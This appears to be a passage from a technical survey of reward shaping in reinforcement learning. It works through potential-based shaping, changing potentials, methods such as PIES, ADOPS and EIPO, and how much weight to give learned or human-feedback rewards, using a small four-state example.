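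Suppose an answer has three tokens, a score of 2 and attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying the score by the weights gives token rewards of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6 instead of 0, 0 and 2. Potential-based shaping without discounting gives the same rewards if the potential is the sum of these token rewards so far, except at the end, where it is 0. The potential is then 0 at the start, 0.4 after the first token, 1.4 after the second and 0 after the third. The shaping rewards are 0.4, 1.0 and −1.4, and adding the score of 2 to the last one gives 0.6.

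The equivalence has two limits. The first is that the attention weights are known only once the answer is complete, so the same opening words can earn different amounts depending on what follows. The potential is therefore defined separately for each finished answer, rather than as a fixed function of the text so far. The best policy still stays the same, because every complete answer keeps its original total. The second limit is that discounting would break this. With γ = 0.9, the original score is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 at the start of the answer, but the divided score is worth 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.486 = 1.786, because part of it arrives earlier.

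### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, but VLM-PBRS refits its potential every 4,000 steps. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change, using the shaping reward

F_k = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

Here Φ_k is the version of the potential in force when the agent leaves s, and Φ_{k+1} is the version in force when it arrives at s′. On the next step the agent leaves s′, and the shaping reward subtracts Φ_{k+1}(s′), using the same version as on arrival. Each state's potential therefore still cancels, and the discounted sum over T steps is

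γᵀΦ_T(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀)

The first term disappears under the same conditions as before, except that one bound must now hold for every version of the potential. The second term does not depend on the agent's actions.

In the four-state example, suppose the agent moves from A to D while Φ(D) is 0.8 and receives a shaping reward of 0.72. The designer then lowers Φ(D) to 0.2 after new labels arrive. When the agent returns to A, the rule still subtracts 0.8, the value of Φ(D) when the agent arrived there. Discounting reduces this to 0.72, which cancels the earlier reward. If the program subtracted the new value instead, the agent would lose only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and keep 0.54. The detour A–D–A–B–G would then return 0.729 + 0.54 = 1.269, more than the 0.9 for the direct route.

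The rule allows the potential to change for any reason, so the designer can update it from human feedback, value estimates or a schedule. Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends on the agent's own learning, the training reward for a transition depends on the agent's history as well as on s, a and s′, so the original states no longer fully describe the training problem. A proof for the larger problem, which includes that history in the state, does not automatically apply to the original one. Wiewiora's equivalence also fails when the potential keeps changing, because no single set of initial values can reproduce it.

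### When stored experience mixes versions

Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. When the potential changes, these algorithms need a rule for handling the shaping rewards already stored. Bahrpeyma describes an error in which the program uses the new potential for the arrival state but keeps the old value for the departure state.

Suppose new labels raise Φ(B) from 0.5 to 0.9. With this error, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while moving back still loses only 0.5, so each round trip gains 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. An agent that moved between A and B forever would collect 0.36/0.19, or about 1.89. Going to the goal would earn only 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.26, so the agent would again prefer to keep moving between A and B.

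Leaving all the stored rewards unchanged doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. If the buffer's records of moves from A to B are recent and its records of moves from B to A are old, their rewards are exactly those in this example, and the algorithm treats them as coming from one task.

The safer method is to recompute both terms of every stored transition with the current potential, as Müller and Kudenko do after each update. Between updates, the whole buffer then uses one fixed potential, so the original theorem applies. But each update makes the agent's value estimates out of date. The correct shaped values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), so if Φ(B) rises by 0.4, every estimate at B must fall by 0.4. The agent has to relearn these values after each update, and Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that frequent changes may hinder convergence.

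### Turning any learned reward into a potential

Some learned rewards score actions instead of states, and a designer may not know how to express such a score as a potential. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bounded reward m(s, a) automatically. The agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a), using −m as its reward. Once learning has finished, this function satisfies, on average,

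Φ(s, a) = −m(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = m(s, a), so the potential-based shaping reward equals the original m.

This is suspect because the agent trains on r + m, and adding an arbitrary reward can change the best policy. Because this potential depends on the action, the guarantee that the best policy stays the same holds only if the agent adds Φ(s, a) back to its learned values before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the amount to add back was the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), so they could skip this step by starting Φ at zero.

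Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later found the error. The shaping rewards from time t onwards telescope to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at time t, so the initial potential gives the right correction only for the first state and action of training.

They demonstrated the problem in a four-cell grid, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an adviser gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more random exploration. Agents that added back the current potential did converge, but they learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good.

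To see why, suppose the adviser gives a reward of 1 for the move from B to G, both learning rates are ½ and all estimates start at zero. When the agent first enters G, it receives the environment reward of 1, and Q for the move rises to 0.5. The shaping reward on this step is zero because it uses the old potential. The same step lowers Φ to −0.5, so the corrected value, Q + Φ, is 0. The move looks no better than one the agent has never tried, whereas without advice its value would be 0.5. After a second visit the corrected value is 0.25, compared with 0.75 without advice. The correction uses the latest potential, but the shaping rewards in Q came from earlier ones, so good advice makes an action look worse until both estimates settle.

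Behboudian and colleagues' remedy, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns Q from r alone and separately learns W(s, a), the discounted sum of advice rewards that it expects to collect. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξW(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the advice has no direct influence, and the usual convergence guarantee for Q applies. PIES found the best policy in the four-cell grid with bad advice, and learned faster than an unadvised agent with good advice in a 20 × 20 grid and in pole balancing.

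The designer still has to choose how quickly to remove the advice. In the four-cell grid, Behboudian and colleagues faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, selecting these values by performance. The choice is harder for a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good.

### Limiting a bonus only where it would change the choice

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PIES and several potential-based conversions on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent without exploration bonuses almost never finds a reward. They wanted to make a novelty bonus for unfamiliar screens safe to use.

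One conversion adds the bonuses during an episode and subtracts their total on the last step. Because later rewards are discounted, the subtraction must be much larger than the early bonuses it cancels. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a penalty of about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. Agents trained with this conversion never scored a point. Another version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. It worked best with a delay of one step, but still scored significantly lower than the plain bonus (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for two variants). The version of PIES that Forbes and colleagues tested shrinks the bonus until it reaches zero halfway through training. It did well at first, but performance fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

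Their own method, ADOPS, keeps two critics, one estimating future environment reward and the other future bonuses. Let V_r and Q_r be the environment-reward estimates under the current policy, V_b the bonus estimate and b the bonus for the current step. The method calculates how far the action falls short of the policy's average when both kinds of reward count:

gap = [V_r(s) + V_b(s)] − [Q_r(s, a) + b + γV_b(s′)]

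If an action is worse than average on environment reward but the bonus would make it look average or better, ADOPS reduces the bonus until the action is just below average. If the action is at least average on environment reward but the bonuses would make it look worse than average, ADOPS raises the bonus until the action looks average. Otherwise it leaves the bonus unchanged.

In the four-state example, an agent that flips a fair coin in every state has a value of about 0.52 at A, and moving to D is about 0.14 worse than average. If D is unfamiliar and carries a bonus of 0.5, and the agent expects no later bonuses, the total for moving to D is about 0.89. That exceeds 0.52, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.14. It would leave a bonus of 0.1 unchanged. An agent can therefore earn a larger bonus for one action than for another, which state-based potentials do not allow, and it can keep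 earning bonuses throughout training.

The proof assumes accurate values for the current policy and that training ends only at "stable" policies, where no change to a single action in a single state would be clearly preferable. Potential-based shaping needs neither assumption. If the critic wrongly rates a good action as worse than average, ADOPS will keep that action below average while the error lasts.

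Critics are inaccurate early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a variant that introduces the correction gradually. Over 20 runs, this variant scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038), and every version of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES. These results come from one game and one kind of bonus. ADOPS accepts any shaping reward, but the experiment doesn't show how well it handles errors in a reward model fitted to human judgements.

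### Time lost to a bad potential

None of these guarantees limits how long learning takes. In the four-state example, the first step to D gives a reward of 0.72 and the first step to B gives 0.45. Consider a Q-learner with a learning rate of ½ that starts every estimate at zero, always takes the move with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. If it goes to D first, its estimate for that move rises to 0.36. Later visits eventually bring the estimate down towards zero, but it always stays positive. The estimate for the move to B remains zero, so the agent never tries it.

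Without shaping, the same agent would choose at random until it found G, which takes ten steps on average. The theorem still holds, because A–B–G is the best route under the shaped reward, but the shaped agent never discovers it. Random exploration would eventually find it, but slowly. If the agent makes a random choice 10% of the time, it has a 5% chance of trying B on each later visit to A, so it needs 20 more visits on average, each at least two steps after the last.

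Müller and Kudenko tested deliberately wrong potentials on the door-open task. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the true positions, and randomly flipped its labels to produce chosen levels of accuracy, with 20 runs at each. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning, and sample efficiency improved at 60% accuracy and above. Even when every label was wrong, the agent learned to optimise the environment reward.

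It is less clear how much the wrong labels slow down learning. Müller and Kudenko write that runs with accuracies below 50% tended to start out worse than the agent without shaping, but also that all the shaped runs outperformed it. They suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made exploration more efficient. The result fits the theorem, but it comes from one task in which random exploration could still find the goal, so it doesn't establish that bad potentials do little harm in other tasks.

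The usefulness of a potential also depends on its zero point. In the four-state example, adding 0.1 to the potential of A, B and D, while keeping G at zero, keeps the agent that always takes the highest-valued move from getting stuck. The reward for each step between those states drops by 0.01, so the estimate for moving to D eventually falls below zero and the agent tries B. The added constant does not change the ranking of states or the best policy.

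Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out which constant to use when the potential is a good guide. They want the first update to raise the estimate of a move to a state with higher potential and lower the estimate of a move to a state with lower potential. If the agent's estimates start at Q₀ and most steps pay the same environment reward r₀, the constant to add to every non-terminal state is

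r₀/(1 − γ) − Q₀

The first term is the return from earning r₀ forever. Without this adjustment, the agent may repeat the first action it tries because that action looks better than the untested ones, or abandon a good action because it looks worse than them.

In a 25 × 25 grid, even the ideal potential V* failed to produce a good policy within 100,000 steps when the estimates started at −1 or 1, though it succeeded when they started at 0. In a second experiment, with a reward only at the goal and a potential based on the distance to it, the agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the initial estimates.

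A large constant can cause a different problem. With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of 0, the formula gives −20. Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so the agent gets a shaping reward of up to about 20 for any step that ends the run. Some agents learned quickly, but others kept returning to the place where a time limit had stopped an earlier run.

The effect also appeared with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the potential was the car's speed. Agents solved the task reliably with two of the constants tested, and the constant that offset the reward of −1 per step gave the best policies. In pole balancing, constants with the wrong sign left performance close to zero. A designer who uses a preference model as the potential therefore has to set this constant deliberately.

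Discounting also causes a problem for potentials that vary smoothly. A move from a state with a positive potential Φ(s) earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.8, this threshold is about 0.008. A robot that makes steady progress but raises the potential by less than the threshold at each step receives a negative shaping reward every time.

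Jeon and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. Discounting in the shaping term made learning unstable, so they set γ = 1 there and kept γ = 0.99 elsewhere. They acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance.

The experiment used three hand-written scores, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical joint positions. One group of agents received these scores directly as extra rewards, another received them as potentials, and a third trained without them. Each group had ten runs. The agents with potentials learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher environment return, but their return varied much less between runs. Its variance was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 without shaping.

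With direct rewards, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the specified target. With potentials it settled at 0.639 metres, so the score influenced it less. Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each score from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large weights on the direct rewards led agents to sacrifice running performance, especially when the score favoured an upright posture, because a running body leans and sways. The potential-based versions were much less sensitive to the weight. This could be useful for scores learned from preferences, because preference data don't determine the scale of the score, although Jeon and colleagues did not test learned scores.

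## Adding a learned reward to the objective

A plain learned term λm stays in the return, so an agent trained on r + λm has a different goal from one trained on r, even if the designer didn't intend this. A potential-based term cancels out over a complete run, so it can't change which policy is best.

### Two reasons for adding a term

Some designers add a learned reward to change the goal, because r leaves out something they care about, such as safety, style or human approval. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.99. A fast route takes 20 steps and returns 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. A route that keeps well away from pedestrians takes 30 steps and returns about 0.75. If a model of human judgements scores the careful route one point higher in total, the robot prefers that route whenever the weight on the model's score is above about 0.08, and it earns less environment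 reward, as the designer intended.

The learned term can also be a penalty. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes work by Saunders and colleagues in which a person watches the agent train and blocks catastrophic actions. Zhang and colleagues note that a block amounts to strong negative feedback.

Other designers are satisfied with r as a definition of success but find it too sparse for the agent to learn from, so they add m to give the agent some feedback on every step. For them, any environment return that the agent gives up in exchange for m is a loss. They also have little to guide them in choosing the sizes of the rewards and penalties, and usually have to try many versions. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the video game Doom, where a designer must decide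 how much to reward the agent for picking up an object and how much to deduct for losing health or ammunition.

These two aims call for different treatment of λ. The designer of the delivery robot has to keep the learned reward term throughout training, but a designer who only wants denser feedback can fade it out or restrict it.

### The weight at which the best policy changes

In the four-state example, suppose the program adds λm to the reward each time the agent enters a state, with m(B) = 0.5, m(D) = 0.8 and zero elsewhere. The direct route A–B–G earns 0.5λ on the first step and the goal reward on the second, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.5λ. An agent that goes to D and stays there earns 0.8λ on every step, for a discounted total of 0.8λ/(1 − 0.9) = 8λ. The two totals are equal when 7.5λ = 0.9, or λ = 0.12.

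| Weight λ | Combined return of A–B–G | Combined return of staying in D | Environment return of the best policy from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.11 | 0.955 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| 0.13 | 0.965 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 |

The best policy from A changes abruptly between λ = 0.11, where it takes the shortest route to the goal, and λ = 0.13, where it never reaches the goal.

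The threshold also depends on where the agent is. From D, staying is still worth 8λ, but returning to the goal is worth only 0.81 + 0.45λ, so staying is better once λ exceeds about 0.107. At λ = 0.11, an agent that enters D while exploring does best to stay there, even though entering D was not the best choice.

A designer rarely knows the task well enough to calculate such a threshold, but a general bound needs only the size of the scores. Let J_r(π) be the expected discounted environment reward of a policy π, and J_m(π) the expected discounted sum of its learned scores. Let π* be optimal for r and π_λ optimal for r + λm. Since no policy does better than π_λ on the combined reward,

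J_r(π_λ) + λJ_m(π_λ) ≥ J_r(π*) + λJ_m(π*)

If every score lies between −M and M, then J_m lies between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ). Rearranging gives

J_r(π*) − J_r(π_λ) ≤ λ[J_m(π_λ) − J_m(π*)] ≤ 2λM/(1 − γ)

The left-hand side is the environment return lost by optimising the sum. At the threshold in the example, the middle expression is 0.12 × (8 − 0.5) = 0.9, which is exactly what the agent loses. The final bound is looser, at 16λ = 1.92 when M = 0.8. If no score is negative, J_m can't fall below zero and the bound halves to 0.96.

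The bound can also show that a weight is safe. Every fixed policy in the example that always makes the same choice in each state earns either 0.9 or 0 from A. A weight below 0.9/16, or about 0.056, therefore can't cost the agent anything, whichever states m gets wrong. (A trained agent is rarely optimal. If its combined return is within ε of the best possible, the bound on the loss rises by ε.)

In longer tasks, this assurance requires a smaller weight. With γ = 0.99 and scores between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 2, more than the value of a final reward of 1. To limit the loss to 0.1, the designer would need a weight of 0.0005, and a term that small may give the agent little guidance.

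### Why repeatable bonuses are the most dangerous errors

The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the bound accounts for an agent that collects the same mistaken bonus on every step. If the agent could collect each bonus only once, an error would do much less harm. Suppose the program adds each state's score to the reward only on the agent's first visit in a run, which requires the agent's state to include a record of where it has been. The best alternative to the direct route is now the detour A–D–A–B–G, which earns 0.729 + 1.205λ. The agent takes the detour if λ exceeds about 0.24, and loses 0.171 of environment return. Increasing λ further doesn't increase this loss, because D gives no bonus after the first visit.

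A repeatable bonus can keep the agent from the goal even when m ranks the states correctly. If the designer corrects m(D) to zero, the only bonus left is 0.5λ for moving from A to B. As before, shuttling between A and B yields a higher return than going to the goal once that bonus exceeds about 0.21, or λ exceeds about 0.42.

An undeserved low score usually deprives the agent of some guidance, but an undeserved high score can give it a reason to stay where it is. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tests this difference with agents that follow a series of instructions. The agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and received a novelty bonus from random network distillation (RND) as well as rewards from simulated models with known faults. One model kept the instructions in order but sometimes gave a reduced reward for an instruction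 the agent had not carried out. With this model, the agent had a success rate of 73.3%, and the area under its learning curve averaged 0.183 with a spread of 0.187, so the runs varied widely. Another model ignored the order and rewarded later instructions before the agent had completed the earlier ones.

Both faults made learning slower than with no instruction reward. An agent without an instruction reward is like one whose reward model gives no reward for any success, so in this experiment false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rewards given out of order could trap the agent in a cycle of useless actions. The reward models based on real vision-language models had faults of this kind too, and all of them gave high scores to trajectories paired with altered instructions.

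### Scale, noise and a changing reward model

The safe range for λ depends on the scale of m, which preference data do not determine. In the four-state example, doubling every score halves the threshold from 0.12 to 0.06. A common remedy is to divide the scores by their standard deviation, which makes a given λ comparable between reward models.

Applying the same treatment to a sparse environment reward shrinks the goal reward as the agent succeeds more often. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps and success earns a single reward of 1 at the end. If the agent succeeds in one run out of ten, the standard deviation of r over all steps is about 0.032, and dividing by it turns the goal reward into about 32. Once the agent succeeds every time, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the goal reward falls to about 10. With λ unchanged, m now counts for about three times as much relative to the goal.

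The extra term also makes returns noisier. If each score contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the discounted return has a standard deviation of λσ/√(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.35, which is large compared with a final reward of 1. The agent can average out this noise over many runs, but not the error of a network that gives D the same wrong score every time. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that a potential-based term can also increase the variance of the policy-gradient update, even though it leaves the average update unchanged.

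If the designer keeps retraining m, the correct values keep changing and the critic's estimates lag behind. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the agent has settled in D, which its critic correctly values at 1.6. New labels then lower m(D) from 0.8 to 0.2. Staying in D is now worth 0.4, while the direct route from A is worth 1.0. But the critic's estimate for D falls slowly, because its target is the small reward plus 0.9 times its previous estimate. With a learning rate of ½, each step in D removes only 5% of the error, so the estimate takes 14 steps to fall below 1.0. At γ = 0.99, each step would remove 0.5%, and halving the error would take about 140 steps.

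Using separate critics for the environment reward (V_r) and the learned scores (V_m), as in ADOPS, makes this easier to manage. If the agent uses V_r + λV_m, a change to λ takes effect immediately, and retraining m affects only V_m.

### Human feedback alongside the task reward

The designer can also use m to influence the agent's choices directly, without adding it to the reward. The TAMER+RL experiments compared these options, using the model m(s, a) that a TAMER agent fits to a trainer's approval and disapproval. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) took two such models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19. They used each to help a Sarsa agent learn Mountain Car, where r is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top of the hill.

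They tested eight methods, with at least 30 runs of 500 episodes for each. Four of the methods became the focus of their later work:

- Reward addition trains the agent on r + λm.
- Q augmentation adds λm to the agent's Q-values, both when it chooses an action and when it updates its estimates.
- Action biasing adds λm to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action.
- Control sharing sometimes takes the action that m ranks highest, and otherwise leaves the choice to the agent.

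Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run with both trainers' models, and control sharing came second. Reward addition also did better than Sarsa alone. Turning the learned model m into a potential had the least influence of the eight methods. Knox and Stone suggest that the trainers' feedback compared the actions available in a state and contained little information about which states were better.

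The 2010 results used the best weight for each method, which a designer would not know in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) therefore tried a range of weights and added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing outperformed both Sarsa and the feedback model on both tasks, in total reward and final performance, and were the least sensitive to the weight. On the pole task, reward addition made no significant difference even at its best weight. They conclude that human feedback helps more when it directly influences the choice of action than when it alters the agent's value estimates.

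The four-state example suggests why. Action biasing counts the mistaken score once, whereas reward addition counts it again on every future step. An agent that has accurate Q-values for r and uses action biasing at A compares 0.9 + 0.5λ for moving to B with 0.729 + 0.8λ for moving to D. It chooses D only if λ exceeds 0.57, compared with 0.12 under reward addition. The weight still matters with action biasing, because an agent that reaches D by accident will stay there if λ is above about 0.10.

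Human approval also differs from an ordinary reward because a trainer who approves of an action has usually considered its later consequences. An agent that adds up approval over future steps therefore counts those consequences twice. Zhang and colleagues report that MacGlashan and colleagues used synthetic feedback in 2017 and found that an algorithm's convergence depends critically on whether it receives the kind of feedback it assumes.

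Both TAMER+RL tasks were small, and one of the researchers trained the feedback model for the pole task, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to larger problems. A later system, DQN-TAMER, trains a feedback agent and a deep Q-learning agent in parallel and chooses actions from a weighted average of their policies. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues still regarded the best way to combine the two rewards as an open question.

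### Fading the weight on a schedule

In most of the successful TAMER+RL methods, the influence of m fades over time. The 2010 experiments multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode, which halves it about every 34 episodes. If the four-state example used this schedule, with λ starting at 1 and a time limit on each run, the weight would fall below 0.12 after 105 runs.

Fading λ to zero removes the conflict between m and r in the long run. The bound 2λM/(1 − γ) shrinks with λ, so the best policy for the sum eventually earns almost as much environment reward as the best policy for r. But the bound applies only to optimal policies, and an agent that has spent 105 runs in D may have learned very little about how to reach G. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, as described in the previous section, agents did well with a novelty bonus, but their performance collapsed as the bonus approached zero.

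The agent's initial Q-values also affect how much it gains from the advice. Knox and Stone found that Sarsa on its own learned Mountain Car best when its Q-values started at 0, which is optimistic because every real return is negative. This worked badly with human guidance because the agent tried the recommended actions first, their values fell, and the untried actions then looked better. Nearly all the combined methods did better when the Q-values started at about −120.

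A single schedule gives every state the same weight, although the trainer may have commented on only a few. In 2012, Knox and Stone let the trainer give feedback at any time and gave each region of the state space its own weight, which rises where the trainer has recently given feedback and decays elsewhere. They tested each condition with three runs, too few to show statistical significance, but every condition did better than Sarsa, earning almost twice as much reward even in the closest comparison.

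### Learning the weight from environment return

A schedule reduces good and bad advice at the same rate. Hu and colleagues instead learn a separate weight z for each state and action, so that the agent trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a)m(s, a)

Adding a learned reward to the objective can be treated as a two-level problem. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy on the combined reward. At the upper level, the program adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more environment reward.

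For the agent that flips a fair coin in every state, moving from A to D has an advantage of about −0.14 under r. Raising z for that move would make the agent choose it more often and reach the goal more slowly, so the upper level lowers z. It can make z negative, which turns the mistaken bonus at D into a penalty.

If φ denotes the parameters of the weight function, Hu and colleagues prove that the upper-level gradient is

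∇J(φ) = E[∇ log π(a | s) Q_π(s, a)]

where both gradients are taken with respect to φ and Q_π counts only the environment reward. The difficulty is working out how the policy π changes with the weights, since they affect it only through training. The paper gives three approximations. One supplies the weights to the policy as an extra input. Another differentiates through the agent's latest update, and the third also keeps track of how earlier updates depended on the weights.

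Hu and colleagues first tested their algorithms on a version of pole balancing in which r was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. The shaping reward was 0.1 whenever the agent pushed the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Other tests used simulated robots and deliberately harmful shaping rewards. They report that the algorithms made full use of the helpful rewards, and ignored the harmful ones or made them helpful. The theorem gives the direction in which exact weights should change, but it doesn't guarantee that approximate updates will find the best weights.

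Gupta and colleagues let the program learn more of the combined reward. In one version, it is

f(s, a) + φ₂r(s, a) + φ₃m(s, a)

where the program learns the function f and both weights, along with the discount factor the agent uses in training. If m is misleading, the upper level can set φ₃ to zero. There may be many equally good solutions, including one that always ignores m, so the upper level also penalises a high discount factor. This favours rewards that tell the agent quickly whether an action was good, because only such rewards lead to good policies when the agent looks a short way ahead.

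The available combinations include r alone, so the best one can do no worse than r, except for any return lost to the penalty. This assumes that the lower-level training converges to a fixed policy for each reward and that the upper level finds the best combination, though a gradient search may stop before finding it. Two-level methods also need more computation because, as Bahrpeyma points out, differentiating through the learning process adds another optimisation problem.

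Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, avoid that differentiation by training a second agent. This agent's action is a number, which the program multiplies by a fixed weight and adds to r. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to choose numbers that lead the first agent to more environment reward. Because each agent changes while the other is learning, the program limits the mismatch by recalculating the learned part of the reward with the newest reward agent whenever it draws old transitions from the replay buffer. The method worked on simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge having no formal proof that it converges.

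All these methods need some environment reward to learn from. Until the agent in the four-state example first reaches G, every estimate of Q_π is zero, and the upper level has no reason to prefer one weight to another. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, respond by adding both a learned reward and a novelty bonus to r. The bonus for a group of similar states is

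c/√(n + (c/B)²)

where n is the number of earlier visits, B is the largest possible bonus and c sets how fast the bonus falls. With c = B = 1, it starts at 1, drops to 0.5 after three visits and reaches 0.1 after 99. A bonus of this kind loses its value as the agent repeats it. Bonuses for unpredictability need not: a screen showing random noise can hold an agent's attention forever.

### Holding the environment return in place

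Another approach limits the harm directly. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) have the agent maximise r plus a bonus, subject to the constraint that it earns as much environment reward as the best policy for r alone. In the ideal version of this problem, the bonus affects only the choice between policies that are equally good under r.

The best environment return is unknown, so their algorithm, EIPO, trains two policies. One maximises r, and the other maximises (1 + α)r plus the bonus. A larger α gives more weight to the environment reward. After each stage of training, the program compares the environment returns of the two policies and updates

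α ← α − β[J_r(mixed policy) − J_r(environment-only policy)]

where β is a step size. If the bonus has led the mixed policy astray, the bracket is negative and α rises. If the mixed policy earns more environment reward than the other, α falls and the bonus gains influence.

With m as the bonus in the four-state example, α = 0 corresponds to λ = 1, and the mixed policy stays in D. Its environment return is 0, compared with 0.9 for a policy that has learned the direct route. With β = ½, each update raises α by 0.45. The mixed policy switches to the direct route when 1/(1 + α) falls below 0.12, which takes 17 updates if both policies train fully between updates. The two environment returns are then equal, and α stops changing.

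This works because the environment-only policy has found the goal. If neither policy has found it, both returns are zero, α does not change, and the mixed policy can remain in D. In practice, EIPO protects only the best environment return its comparison policy has reached. It also estimates each policy's return from data gathered by the other, an estimate that is accurate only while the two behave similarly.

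Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND novelty bonus on 61 Atari games. Their baselines were PPO with r alone and PPO with r plus the bonus, using the single weight that worked best across the games. Adding the fixed bonus did substantially better than r alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* but substantially worse in *James Bond*. EIPO matched the better baseline in both games, and the paper reports consistent gains across the full set. These results may not extend to learned scores, because a novelty bonus fades as the agent explores, whereas a faulty preference model can keep rewarding the same mistake.

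The constraint suits a designer who added m only to speed up learning. It would rule out the delivery robot's careful route, which has a lower return under r. A designer who wants that route could instead require at least 90% of the best environment return. The careful route would just pass, with a return of 0.747 compared with the best return of 0.826.

### Learned scores in games and robotics

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) shows that an added reward term can help a great deal when the program applies it selectively. A person labeled states and actions in recorded play of two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing, as good or bad, and an ensemble of neural networks learned to predict these labels. The agent received an extra reward of 1 for taking the action that the ensemble predicted to be best, but only if the networks agreed closely enough. Their predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar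 states, so the agent received no bonus there. This replaces many possible false positives with false negatives, which *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* found less harmful.

The agent scored about 180 in Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. The confidence measure uses the standard deviation of the action numbers that the networks choose, which is questionable because the numbering is arbitrary. A split between actions 1 and 2 counts as closer agreement than a split between actions 1 and 6.

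A language model can supply preferences in place of a person. *Motif* (2023) does this in NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short text messages. Llama 2 70B compares pairs of messages, and a reward model learns from its preferences. Given a message about a staircase and the message "It's solid stone," Llama 2 associated the staircase with progress. It showed no preference between "It's solid stone" and an empty message. Some language models have too little knowledge of the game to make such judgements. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

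*Motif* also ranks messages from a held-out set by their learned reward, so a designer can see what the added term is likely to encourage. The designer should check whether the agent can produce the top-ranked messages at will. For example, a message about a staircase could appear each time the agent steps onto the stairs. If the program gave the full reward every time, the agent could collect it repeatedly by stepping on and off, just as it could by moving between A and B.

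In robotics, Müller and Kudenko's 2026 comparison, described in the previous section, is consistent with the concern about false positives. Adding the raw preference score to r hindered learning on several tasks, but adding the potential-based version did not. However, *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models* (2024) cites work in which noisy vision-language rewards were useful for pretraining, before the agent learned its final task.

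A learned term may also do worse than simpler ways of encouraging exploration. Li and Huang (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an estimator on the agent's own experience to assign rewards to steps where the environment gave none. The estimator assigned a reward only when its confidence passed a threshold. In FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm must move its tip to a target, r was −1 until the tip reached the target and 0 once it was there. The estimator outperformed two baselines that struggled to learn the task, but a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts poorly, did better than the estimator. On Atari games, Li and Huang report best scores up to four times those of the curiosity method. Occasional lucky runs can raise a method's best score, so these results are weaker evidence that the estimator helps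 reliably.

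## Combining reward models with automatic checks in language-model training

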